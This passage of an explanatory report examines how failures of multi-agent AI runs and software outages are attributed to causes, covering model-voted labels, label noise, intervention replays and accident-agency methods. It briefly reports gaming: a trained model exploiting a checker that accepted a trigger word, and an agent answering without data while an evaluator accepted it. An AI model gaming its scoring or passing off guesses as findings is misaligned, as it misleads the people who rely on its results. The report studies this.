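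He offers no data, but an experiment with 18 security analysts at Google gives his worry some support. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* reports that summaries models wrote alone left out critical details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%. When analysts and models worked together, the analysts needed less effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent. The study is from 2025, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

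Datadog's method is closer to the second arrangement, because a customer's feedback anchors the label and a person reviews the doubtful ones. But the causal chain is the part Hochstein thinks a person should write. A 95% fall in checking time could mean Bits has taken over the tedious work, or that reviewers now accept whatever sounds right. Datadog could test this by putting deliberate mistakes in some chains and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

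### ReCast: three models vote

In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed labels to train a model as well as test one. They collected 1,496 failed runs of Magentic-One and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the whole record of a run and named one step as the root cause, using Who&When's definition. The paper doesn't describe correcting and re-running anything to get the labels.

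| How the label was decided | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid answers agreed | 766 | 51% |
| Two models outvoted the third | 346 | 23% |
| People reviewed the run | 384 | 26% |

Assuming all three models always gave a valid answer, any two chose the same step in about 59% of the runs. LongRCA's students agreed on the step in 40% of theirs, though those runs were six times as long. If two wrong answers never matched, 59% agreement would mean each model was right about 77% of the time.

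That is hard to reconcile with Jin and colleagues' own tests. When they had another recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read whole records in the same way, its answers matched 27% of the human labels for the short Who&When runs and 18% for the Magentic-One runs. For TraceElephant, which includes runs of the same two systems as ReCast's training data, it matched 15% and 8%.

The gap between 77% and these figures is large enough to suggest that the voters often agreed on a step that a human annotator would not have chosen. Other factors may explain part of the gap. Luna may be weaker than the three voters, some of the human labels are wrong, and TraceElephant's annotators followed their own rule of blaming a checking agent for an error it failed to catch.

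### How much three votes are worth

Agreement among three language models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses, because the models' developers train them on much of the same text, including, presumably, the same published post-mortems. If those post-mortems usually attribute failures to the first visible error, all three models may learn to do so as well.

A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

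effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on about 50 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At the same correlation, three voters are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

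Using models from different companies doesn't solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. These models come from the same three companies as ReCast's voters. More accurate models may not help either, since their errors were more strongly correlated in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

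Voting can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

None of these studies asked models to find the step where a run failed. ReCast's failed runs average 26 steps, so models are less likely to pick the same wrong step by chance than the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. But all three models could still pick the same wrong step if it contains a conspicuous error message.

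ReCast's human reviewers looked at the runs where no two models agreed. This was a sensible use of their time, but it missed errors the models shared, because a run where all three make the same mistake counts as unanimous. Datadog's confidence scores have a similar weakness if Bits is confident in its wrong answers. Checking even 50 randomly chosen labels from the 766 unanimous ones would have given a rough error rate. Jin and colleagues don't report such a check, or how often their human reviewers agreed.

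ReCast uses the voted labels to train a small network that reads a larger language model's internal signals and ranks the steps. The network matched the human labels for 45% of Who&When's short runs and 33% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 40% and 24% for the best rival method and 16% and 6% for random guessing. The network evidently learned something from the voted labels about how people assign blame, though this test can't detect errors that people and models share.

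ReCast scored far higher, 91% and 84%, on two benchmarks where Jin and colleagues trained it on part of the same benchmark. The best models without that training reached 64% and 54%. On the first benchmark, Who&When Pro, Xu and Gao had found that models learned a side effect of how the developers inserted the errors. In the test runs of the second, AFTraj-2K, the first step is never the labelled one, and a model could learn this from the training labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports how far a method beats a simple guess based on a step's position.

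### Careless errors and shared habits

Whether wrong labels ruin an agent's training depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the online shop has records of 1,000 outages, all caused by the database running out of connections. In 300 of them, someone had also made a harmless change shortly before the outage.

Suppose two groups of engineers label the same 1,000 outages, and each group gets 300 wrong. The first group is careless, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over six other causes. The second is careful but blames the latest change whenever there is one, so its errors are all on outages that followed a harmless change.

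Now train one agent on each set, and assume that it learns the most common label for each kind of outage. Then test both agents on new outages of the same kinds:

| Trained on labels from | Actually correct | Matches new labels from the same engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Careless engineers | 100% | 70% |
| Engineers who blame the latest change | 70% | 100% |

The first agent learns the right answer because "ran out of connections" gets 70% of the labels and each wrong cause only 5%. A few labels might have misled it, but random errors largely cancel across hundreds. The second agent blames the latest change in all 300 cases where there was one. More labels from the same engineers would only make it more confident. A test that scores agents by exact match with those engineers' labels would also rank the worse agent first.

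In real training, a large model can memorise individual wrong labels, and careless errors don't fully cancel when there are few examples of a particular kind of failure. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tests a related case, in which a model classifies items after seeing labelled examples in its prompt. Making 30% of the labels wrong at random lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, while using the most similar wrong answers instead lowered it by 7.0 points. In a separate comparison, wrong labels that all pointed to one rival answer lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than the same number spread across different answers.

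### Experiments on training

A model trained by rewarding good answers can learn to exploit a predictable mistake in the scoring. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger word "python". Training collapsed when the checker did this every time. When it did so 80% of the time, the model learned much more slowly but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the mistake and learned almost normally.

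Some consistent errors do less damage because the model can't easily exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment on math problems in which the wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical errors. This is fairly similar to training on answers that other models voted for. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. "The latest change caused it" is more like the trigger word, because an agent can give that answer for almost any outage without investigating.

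A consistent error can be harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), systematically shifting people's ratings barely affected a model trained on them, while random errors did more harm. A judge who marks every answer one point too low still ranks them correctly. Consistently blaming the latest change does damage because it alters which cause ranks first.

Experiments on models that diagnose software are rarer. *LogCDM* (2026) presents a model that detects abnormal behaviour in logs. Mislabelling 1% of one part of its training data lowered its score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.029 on one dataset and 0.045 on another. An earlier model lost 37% of its score at the same error rate. A small share of wrong labels may have this much effect because abnormal behaviour is rare in most logs. If only 3% of records are abnormal and 1% of the normal ones are mislabelled as abnormal, about a quarter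 of the records labelled abnormal are actually normal.

The closest real case to "blame the latest change" comes from research on code. To train a model that recognises risky changes, researchers need to know which past change introduced each bug. Many use a rule called SZZ, which takes the lines altered by a bug fix and blames the earlier change that last touched them. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fix may also tidy up unrelated code, and SZZ then blames a change that didn't introduce the bug. *ReDef* (2025) cites a study in which only about half of the changes that SZZ blamed had introduced a bug.

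In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how such labels affect the models trained on them. They labelled the histories of Linux and the security library OpenSSL in 28 ways and trained 840 models to recognise changes that introduce security flaws. The labels came from the original SZZ rule, a version of it that traces the faulty lines further back, a method assisted by a language model or, for Linux, the developers' own notes.

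The original rule did no measurable harm. Models trained on its labels scored 0.0457 on average, the same as with deeper tracing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained on labels made with a language model's help averaged 0.0437. For Linux, adding the original rule's labels to the developers' own raised the score from 0.0247 to 0.0265, but the increase may be luck.

This doesn't show that the habit is safe, because all of these models were barely better than chance and bad labels could not have made them much worse. The developers' labels were also part of every Linux training set, and the test labels for OpenSSL came from the deeper-tracing rule, not from people. The labels made with a language model's help did best on a harder task, pointing to the faulty lines in 40 changes that two researchers had checked by hand. Combined with a strict rule for identifying fixes,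 they significantly beat 7 of the 15 alternatives.

Sun and colleagues tried to remove bad labels before training their system. They trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the remaining labels, and removed labels that looked improbable. Their system found the change that caused the failure more often than the systems they compared it with, but they had also changed the model's design, so it isn't clear how much the filtering helped. Filtering should work best on careless errors, because they don't fit the pattern of the other labels. It will tend to keep errors that many labelers make in the same way, because the model can learn to predict them.

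None of these experiments varied the habits of people who label outages or failed AI runs, so it is still unknown how much those habits affect a trained diagnostic agent.

### Training on the spread of answers

If several people label each failure, developers can train an agent on all their answers instead of only the most popular one. Suppose ten annotators read the run in which agents counted a museum's paintings. Six choose step 3, three choose step 9 and one chooses step 6. An ordinary label would record only step 3, but a *soft label* gives step 3 a weight of 0.6, step 9 a weight of 0.3 and step 6 a weight of 0.1.

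Training then reduces a penalty, the cross-entropy, which compares these weights with the probabilities that the agent gives to each step:

penalty = −sum over steps of (annotators' weight × ln(agent's probability))

An agent that gives step 3 a probability of 98% and the other two steps 1% each gets a penalty of 0.02 under the ordinary label and 1.85 under the soft one. An agent whose probabilities match the annotators' weights gets 0.51 and 0.90. The first agent's certainty therefore earns it the lower penalty under the ordinary label, but the second agent does better under the soft label because its probabilities reflect that step 9 is a serious candidate.

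*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the spread of their answers is a better training target than any single vote. Developers don't need special software to train on that spread. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels, which encode the spread directly, with showing the model single answers drawn at random from the annotators or repeating the example with different answers.

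The benefit may be modest. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested such methods on Arabic comments that annotators had judged for sexism. Training on soft labels or individual annotators' labels changed which comments the models and annotators agreed on more than it changed their overall agreement.

Jin and colleagues could easily have tried soft labels, since they already had three votes per run. In the 346 runs where two models outvoted the third, they could have given the minority's step a weight of one third, but they trained on the majority's step alone. In the 766 unanimous runs, a soft label would have been the same as an ordinary one. Likewise, if ten engineers all blame the latest change out of habit, the soft label gives that change a weight of 1, and an agent learns the habit just as it would from an ordinary label.

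## DoVer: testing an attribution by changing the run

Soft labels still record opinions about a failure. An *intervention test* checks an opinion by changing the suspected cause, running the system again and seeing whether the failure goes away. Ma and colleagues, who had found many doubtful labels in Who&When, proposed using these tests instead of comparing diagnoses with labels. They call their method DoVer, short for "do-then-verify".

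### From a failed log to a verdict

DoVer needs runs that it can restart partway through. Ma and colleagues therefore had Magentic-One attempt the Who&When questions again, saved its state at every step and collected the new failures. They did the same with MathChat, a team of agents that solves math problems. DoVer then works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the log into attempts, cutting it wherever the team made a new plan.
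2. For each attempt, the model names the agent and step it suspects and gives a reason.
3. The model writes a correction, which is either a new instruction from the Orchestrator at that point or a change to the Orchestrator's plan.
4. A program restores the state just before the suspected step, inserts the correction and lets the team continue. It does this three times, because the agents' choices are partly random.

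A run with three attempts can have three hypotheses and three tests, so nobody has to decide which error was the root cause. Each hypothesis then gets one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Result of the three re-runs |
|---|---|
| Validated | At least two succeeded |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeeded, but in at least two the agents carried out the correction and got about one milestone further |
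| Refuted | Fewer than two succeeded, and in at least two the agents carried out the correction without getting that much further |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

The milestones, at most five per question, come from a human-written solution. GPT-5 judges whether the team reached them and whether it carried out the correction, so these verdicts still depend partly on an LLM.

### Case 3 again

One validated hypothesis concerns Case 3, the question about the Chicago landmark. The model attributed the failure to WebSurfer's aimless scrolling through NASA's picture archive. Its correction was an instruction to search the archive directly, restrict the search to 1–7 August 2015 and look for "city lights" or "horizon". The team then found the picture and correctly answered "Holabird".

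This shows that a better instruction at that point was enough to rescue the run, but not that WebSurfer was at fault. DoVer can edit only the Orchestrator's messages, so the result is equally consistent with the Orchestrator having given a poor instruction. The correction also replaced scrolling with a search, so it didn't repair the scrolling.

### What happened to 234 hypotheses

| Failed tasks | Corrections tested | Re-runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
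|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, other easy questions | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus (math problems) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Ma and colleagues report that DoVer turned 18–28% of failed "trials" into successes on AssistantBench and GAIA, and 49% on GSMPlus. A trial is one attempt within a log, and the percentages are shares of re-runs, not of failed tasks. The 49% excludes 73 of the 214 failed GSMPlus tasks because DoVer produced no correction for them, sometimes because the model wrongly decided that there had been no mistake.

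DoVer validated or refuted about 30% to 60% of the hypotheses, depending on the dataset. The paper concludes that DoVer "verifies or falsifies most hypotheses", but 123 of the 234 verdicts in the table (53%) were inconclusive.

Many verdicts were inconclusive because the agents didn't carry out the correction. In Case 21, the correction required WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer had no tool for this, so the hypothesis was never really tested. Ma and colleagues then added the missing tool and improved WebSurfer's handling of PDFs, after which DoVer could solve Case 21 and two other cases.

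A refuted hypothesis can still be right, because a correction can fail for other reasons. It may be a poor remedy for the right step, or the agents may make another mistake later. If the museum team opens the correct report but copies a number from the wrong row, the run fails even though the original mistake is gone. In Case 46, though, the hypothesis that WebSurfer had failed to find a file was wrong. WebSurfer had already opened the file, so opening it again changed nothing.

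### Runs that recover on their own

A failed run may also succeed on a second try with nothing changed. Ma and colleagues don't report re-running from the suspected step without a correction, so we can't tell how many of DoVer's successes came from its corrections. They tried two methods in which the model criticises its own final answer, and neither fixed any of 26 failed tasks. But these methods start from the end of the run, so the results don't show how often restarting from the middle without a correction would succeed.

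Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, made this comparison on failures of their own. They restored each run just before a local error and continued it both with the original step and with a corrected one:

| System and tasks | Rescued with nothing changed | Rescued with the step corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% |
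| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Corrections clearly helped in four of the seven settings, but GSMPlus wasn't one of them. Corrected runs there succeeded almost exactly as often as DoVer's, but 42.1% succeeded with no correction, and the remaining difference could be chance. We can't measure the effect of DoVer's corrections by subtracting 42 from its 49, because the two studies used different runs and corrected different steps. Still, most of DoVer's successes on GSMPlus may have been second tries that happened to work. DoVer's GAIA results are more convincing, since Magentic-One runs rarely recovered without a correction.

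Requiring two successes out of three doesn't solve the problem. If an untouched re-run succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least two successes in three is:

3q²(1 − q) + q³

A useless correction has a 38% chance of being "validated" when q is 0.42, but only a 0.3% chance when q is 0.03. More re-runs help only if some are done without the correction, and detecting small effects takes many re-runs. Reliably distinguishing a 42% success rate from a 49% one would take roughly 700 re-runs with the correction and 700 without it.

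Successful runs are unstable too. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 tasks that had succeeded once and ran each three more times. Of the 162 new runs, 85 failed. They also describe a re-run that got the right answer without fixing anything. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the original run had failed to extract the weather data. The re-run also lacked the data but answered 30% based on "general historical patterns", and the evaluator accepted it.

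### Scoring against an untouched copy

A better test compares each correction with an untouched run from the same point. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built this into their benchmark, which simulates the back office of an online retailer. A diagnostic model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. Its score is:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

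Each rate comes from five continuations. Both sets must start at the same step, because the chance of recovery depends on where the run restarts. Canale and Soulis selected failures that rarely recovered when restarted at the agent's first irreversible action, and 3.5% of those restarts succeeded. Restarts from randomly chosen steps succeeded 27.7% of the time with nothing changed.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points. The models disagreed most about a run in which an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent a missing or incomplete email:

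| Proposed change | Models | Successes with the change | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: issue a larger refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Changes at step 34 and step 43 both helped, though only one of those steps could have matched a label. Canale and Soulis say that their score measures effective interventions, not root causes. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a change at either step can fix the run. As with the but-for test, someone still has to choose which step to call the root cause.

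Five continuations are also too few to judge a single diagnosis. If two actions each lead to success half the time, their success counts will differ by three or more about one time in nine. The benchmark averages over 62 failures, which reduces this noise, but none of the differences between the 13 models was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The choice between replay and labels may still affect which model looks best. Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step that the other models chose most. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure, with 87%, but eighth on causal repair. Across all 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because the repair scores were so close.

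### Corrections that give too much help

A correction can also make a failed run succeed by doing the agent's work for it. DoVer gives the right answer to the model that writes the corrections, with an instruction not to reveal it. A model given the answer "Holabird" can follow that instruction and still suggest a search that nobody would have thought of without knowing the answer.

ReplayRCA is stricter, because the diagnostic model is told that the run failed but not why, can change only one action, and has little opportunity to pass messages to the agent. Even so, the change may simply supply the missing last action. When models themselves chose the final step as the one to change, 90% of the continuations succeeded.

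*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at the suspected step, without a written correction, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This method can't leak the answer, but it will reveal little about a mistake the agent makes every time.

A further control would help show whether a correction works because of its location or its content. Luan and colleagues rescued 20.2% of 536 failures by intervening at a suspicious step, compared with 3.7% at a random step. But the agents got advice about the suspected problem only at the suspicious steps, so the advice may have mattered more than the location. Giving the same advice at random steps would have helped show which mattered more.

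### When the test blames the wrong step

The experimenter also has to decide what to do with the rest of the run. The August 2026 study *When Failures Propagate* shows how much this decision matters. Its agents answer questions through a chain of document searches. The researchers changed one fact in the results of a known search, let the agent continue, and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer.

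Two tests then tried to identify the altered search. Both restored clean results for one search at a time, starting with the earliest, and picked the first search whose repair led to the right answer. In one test, the later searches stayed the same and only the answer was regenerated. In the other, the agent redid everything after the repair.

| Search that the researchers altered | Found when later searches were kept | Found when later searches were redone |
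|---|---|---|
| First (91 runs) | 88% | 92% |
| Second (51 runs) | 59% | 14% |

In one example, an agent had to name the president of the new country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. It had to find Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search, and the agent concluded that its documents did not name the president. *When Failures Propagate* reports that the diagnosis correctly identified the second search as the cause when the later searches were kept, but wrongly identified the first when they were redone.

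Redoing the searches probably removed the fault. The researchers had altered only the results the agent saw, not the underlying documents, so when the agent restarted after the first search, it ran the second search again and got clean results. The run could then succeed, and its success counted in the test as the result of "repairing" a search that had been fine all along. A re-run from the same point without the repair would have exposed this, but the researchers had not yet done one.

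Keeping the later searches causes the opposite problem. If a false result sends the agent looking for the president of the wrong country, correcting that result won't help while the later search is still about the wrong country. In 27 failed runs, the researchers had altered a fact in the first search that the agent needed for a later one. Redoing the later searches identified the altered search in 89% of these runs, while keeping them identified it in 70%.

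Which test is better therefore depends on how the fault spread, which the investigator may not know in advance. The samples are small, and both tests used the right answer. For faults in the second search, a language model that only read the record was right 49% of the time, compared with 59% for the better test, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Testing a patch

For software incidents, the natural intervention is a repair. *MicroRemed* (2025) has models write repair scripts that run in the faulty system. *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, presents TraceRoot, a 2026 benchmark in which an agent reads the logs and edits the faulty source file. A program then tries to reproduce the incident with the patch in place, so scoring doesn't require an LLM judge.

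Three models with reasoning enabled each fixed all five incidents, and three without it fixed one each, mostly because they never finished. Five incidents are enough to show a gap that large, but not to rank the three models with perfect scores.

In the online shop, a test like this could pass a patch that reversed the cache change, raised the connection limit or repaired the failover script. That would be fairer than requiring an exact match with a label. But the test might also pass a patch that turned half the shoppers away, unless it checked that they could still buy things.

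### Failures that nobody can run again

All of these tests need a reasonably faithful copy of the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states that looked identical to the originals, in a system whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of 24 when it was 20%, because the saved state left out the current position in the random number sequence. The restored copies always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list DoVer among the methods that report no measured check against the original run.

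Small differences between a replay and the original run may not matter much, however. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs and reproduced 42 under the declared settings, or 68 when they reset the random numbers before every step. Most of the extra 26 had differed only in printed text about when login tokens expire. Four had differences in their databases, but the final grade never changed in the experiment. An untouched control that starts from the same copy also keeps the comparison fair, even if the copy doesn't quite match the original.

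Changes in the outside world are harder to control. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, a request to Wikipedia's server succeeded during the original run but was refused during the replay. Expired records, like those behind Datadog's discarded labels, make a replay impossible. For web-browsing tasks that it can't rerun, *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces the experiment with a language model's judgment of whether a correction would have worked.

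Accidents involving people are even harder to test by rerunning events with a change. Investigators cannot rerun Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 with the crew responding differently. They can recreate the false sensor readings in a simulator, but pilots in such a test will expect something to go wrong.

If the cause lies in how an organisation works, there may be no single step to change. Engineers can rerun the shop's outage with a working failover script and confirm that the shop stays up. But if nobody had tested the script because managers always put new features first, engineers couldn't test that explanation in the same way, because they can't rerun years of the company's history with different priorities.

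## How accident agencies record causes without naming a single one

Investigators of plane crashes and hospital deaths can rarely rerun the events, but they still have to record what caused them. Several agencies have changed their rules so that investigators don't have to pick a single cause, and benchmark developers could copy parts of those changes.

### How Australia gave up "the cause"

Before 1983, Australian air-accident reports named a "cause". That year, investigators were criticised at a tribunal hearing for listing only a pilot's action when other factors had also contributed. They switched to listing "significant factors", meaning those without which the accident would not have happened. But according to the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), they generally listed a factor only if they were certain or nearly certain about it. Most lists still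 consisted of pilots' actions and technical faults, because investigators could rarely be that certain about an organisation's role.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which took over this work in 1999, now lists *contributing factors*. To qualify, an event or condition must increase risk. It must also be something without which at least one of these would probably not have happened:

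- the accident itself
- the harm it did, or harm as serious as that
- another contributing factor.

This is the but-for test with some fixes. For instance, a factor must increase risk, which rules out the online shop's founders as a cause of its outage. The ATSB gives the example of a train driver who arrives ten minutes late for work, so his train leaves late and hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if he had been on time, but leaving ten minutes late doesn't increase risk, so it isn't a contributing factor.

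The ATSB defines "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66%. It took this figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had defined such words for its own reports. This standard is stricter than the "more likely than not" of a civil court and looser than "beyond reasonable doubt".

Investigators put each suspected factor through up to three tests:

1. **Existence.** Was the factor really there? For fatigue, they might look for witnesses who saw the person yawning, or for records of long shifts and little sleep.
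2. **Influence.** Did it affect the accident, the harm or a known contributing factor? They check whether it came at the right time, whether it was strong enough, and whether something else explains the same facts.
3. **Importance.** If it existed but they can't show that it had an influence, is it still worth reporting because it could matter next time?

For every key finding, investigators fill in a table that lists each piece of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports or opposes the finding. They must include opposing evidence. The tables stay inside the bureau, but the analysis section of the published report draws on them.

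The bureau also keeps a structured record of the factors. In conference slides, Walker (2006) shows part of the record for a runway overrun. Each row names a factor, such as "long landing", and gives its type, whether it existed, what kind of finding it became and, where relevant, a risk level. A root-cause label could easily take this form.

Factors that pass the third test but not the second appear in reports as "other factors that increased risk". The ATSB's current guide, *Investigation report terminology*, warns that such a factor may still have contributed. Some factors get this label because they probably had no influence, and others because there was too little evidence to decide. A benchmark should keep these two groups apart, because a diagnostic agent that names a factor from the first group is probably wrong, while one that names a factor from the second could be right or wrong.

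### One link at a time

The last part of the definition, "another contributing factor", matters most for causes far from the accident. Suppose a ship runs aground because its first mate made a mistake out of fatigue, and the shift roster caused the fatigue. A court would ask whether a different roster would have prevented the grounding, whereas the ATSB asks only whether it would have prevented the fatigue, and then tests separately whether the mate would have made the mistake if he hadn't been tired.

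If the first two links are each 67% likely, the chance that a different roster would have prevented the mate's mistake could be as low as

0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45

and with a third link of the same strength, the chance that it would have prevented the grounding could be as low as 0.30. The roster is a contributing factor all the same. With links of 90%, the three-link figure would be 0.73, so the label "contributing factor" can cover both a strong connection to the accident and a weak one.

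The ATSB accepts this because the findings that could prevent the most accidents concern organisations and regulators, and these are also the hardest to tie to a particular crash. If investigators had to prove the whole chain at once, they would mostly report what the crew did. But the ATSB also says that investigators should generally not report an organisational problem that nobody could practicably fix. This is another stop rule, so even this list depends partly on what people can fix.

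### A finding about the regulator

In May 2005 a Metro 23 airliner crashed into terrain near Lockhart River in Queensland. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) regulated the airline, and the ATSB found, among other things, that limitations in the design of CASA's oversight had contributed to CASA not detecting fundamental problems in how the airline managed safety.

The test of existence is whether the oversight had these limitations. CASA's chief executive conceded that it had "room for improvement", so at least part of this was undisputed.

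For the test of influence, investigators first have to state what the factor influenced. Here it was CASA's failure to detect the airline's problems, not the crash. The ATSB concluded that better-designed oversight would probably have found those problems. The ATSB had already linked them to the crew's actions, through the airline's safety measures and the conditions the crew were working in. The oversight therefore qualified as a contributing factor, and the test of importance wasn't needed.

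CASA's chief executive replied that he did not accept that CASA had "caused the errors on the flight deck", which the ATSB had not claimed. About five links connect the oversight to the crash, and if each has a probability of 67%, the chance that better oversight would have prevented the crash could be only 14%. The ATSB could therefore be right about the link it identified even if better oversight would probably not have prevented the crash. Anyone who uses such findings as labels needs to record what each factor influenced, or readers will mistake a finding about one link for a claim about the whole accident.

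The ATSB left poor cooperation between the two pilots off the list, though many experts might have thought it had probably played a part. There was no usable cockpit voice recording, and the ATSB decided that it couldn't be more than 66% sure. The list does include a regulator's office because better evidence about it survived, which doesn't show that the office mattered more than how the pilots worked together.

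The coroner who held the inquest praised the method and rejected a complaint from CASA's lawyers that it was biased towards blaming organisations. But the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that he questioned the 66% threshold for human behaviour and thought less relevant issues should need less proof than highly relevant ones. He also doubted that anyone could make such judgments so precisely.

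The ATSB's 66% threshold for "probable" is only approximate. The agency used 75% until early 2007 and considered the difference minimal in practice. Its current guide presents the percentages as an indication of meaning, not a measurement. Nobody can check them against accidents either, because nobody can rerun a flight with better supervision from CASA. Software engineers could run such a check by rating one causal link in each of 100 outages as "probable" and then testing each link by rerunning the system. At least 66 of the links should hold up.

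### "Probable cause" and the international rules

The US National Transportation Safety Board still issues a "probable cause", which need not be a single event. The board's manual also allowed a "collective sequence" of conditions and events that most probably caused the accident, according to a passage the ATSB quotes from a 2000 study by the research organisation RAND. The board often names contributing factors as well.

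The RAND study found two problems with how people used "probable cause." Lawyers treated the finding as a "roadmap to liability" and planned their lawsuits around it. "Probable" also had no fixed meaning. The board and the parties demanded more certainty when an accident was in the news, so evidence that would have been enough in an obscure case could be too weak to name a cause.

International rules allow both approaches. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets them in Annex 13 to its founding convention. In the 2008 text, ICAO defined causes as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof" that led to the accident, and asked for deeper systemic causes as well as immediate ones. ICAO was then considering replacing "causes" with "contributing factors", but later editions use both terms. They define a contributing factor as something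 whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and let countries report either or both.

"Contributing factor" therefore means different things depending on whose definition is used. In Australia, it means something without which the accident, or one of its other factors, would probably not have happened. Annex 13 requires only that the accident would have been less likely without it. NASA's 2006 rules nearly reversed the Australian meaning by reserving the term for something that may have contributed but whose removal "would not by itself have prevented" the outcome. Anyone who pools labels from several agencies should check the definitions first.

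### Why the NHS moved away from root cause analysis

Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from industries such as aviation. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes how the method failed in one large hospital. A surgeon put in the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the room, that an assistant had brought the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it.

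Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with root cause analysis. The first is its name, which implies a single root cause. The other seven would remain even if every report listed several causes. The investigators are usually local staff who lack the expertise of professional accident investigators, and in Britain they had 60 days to finish. They may stop at a cause that is convenient for everybody. They tend to recommend weak remedies such as reminders, and hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the recommended actions. Some causes lie with equipment suppliers, whom a hospital can't control.

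The article calls root cause analysis promising and argues for professional investigators, more analysis of many incidents together and better-designed remedies. It doesn't call for hospitals to abandon the method, but NHS England cites it as evidence for moving away from it. NHS England introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in August 2022. All NHS trusts (the bodies that run England's public hospitals and other health services) have had to follow the framework since autumn 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026).

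NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022, last revised September 2025) tells investigators to explore "multiple contributory factors" instead of looking for a root cause. They consider the six parts of a "work system", which are the people, their tasks, their tools, the immediate surroundings, the organisation and the world outside it. They should also find out how staff do the job on an ordinary day. Any outage report would benefit from including this, because someone describing an ordinary day would learn that the nightly backups kept setting off the shop's alert. According to NHS England's *PSII overview* (2022), the analysis produces "an agreed set of findings", which the team uses to develop safety actions.

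The main differences between the four sets of rules are in how they treat confidence and links:

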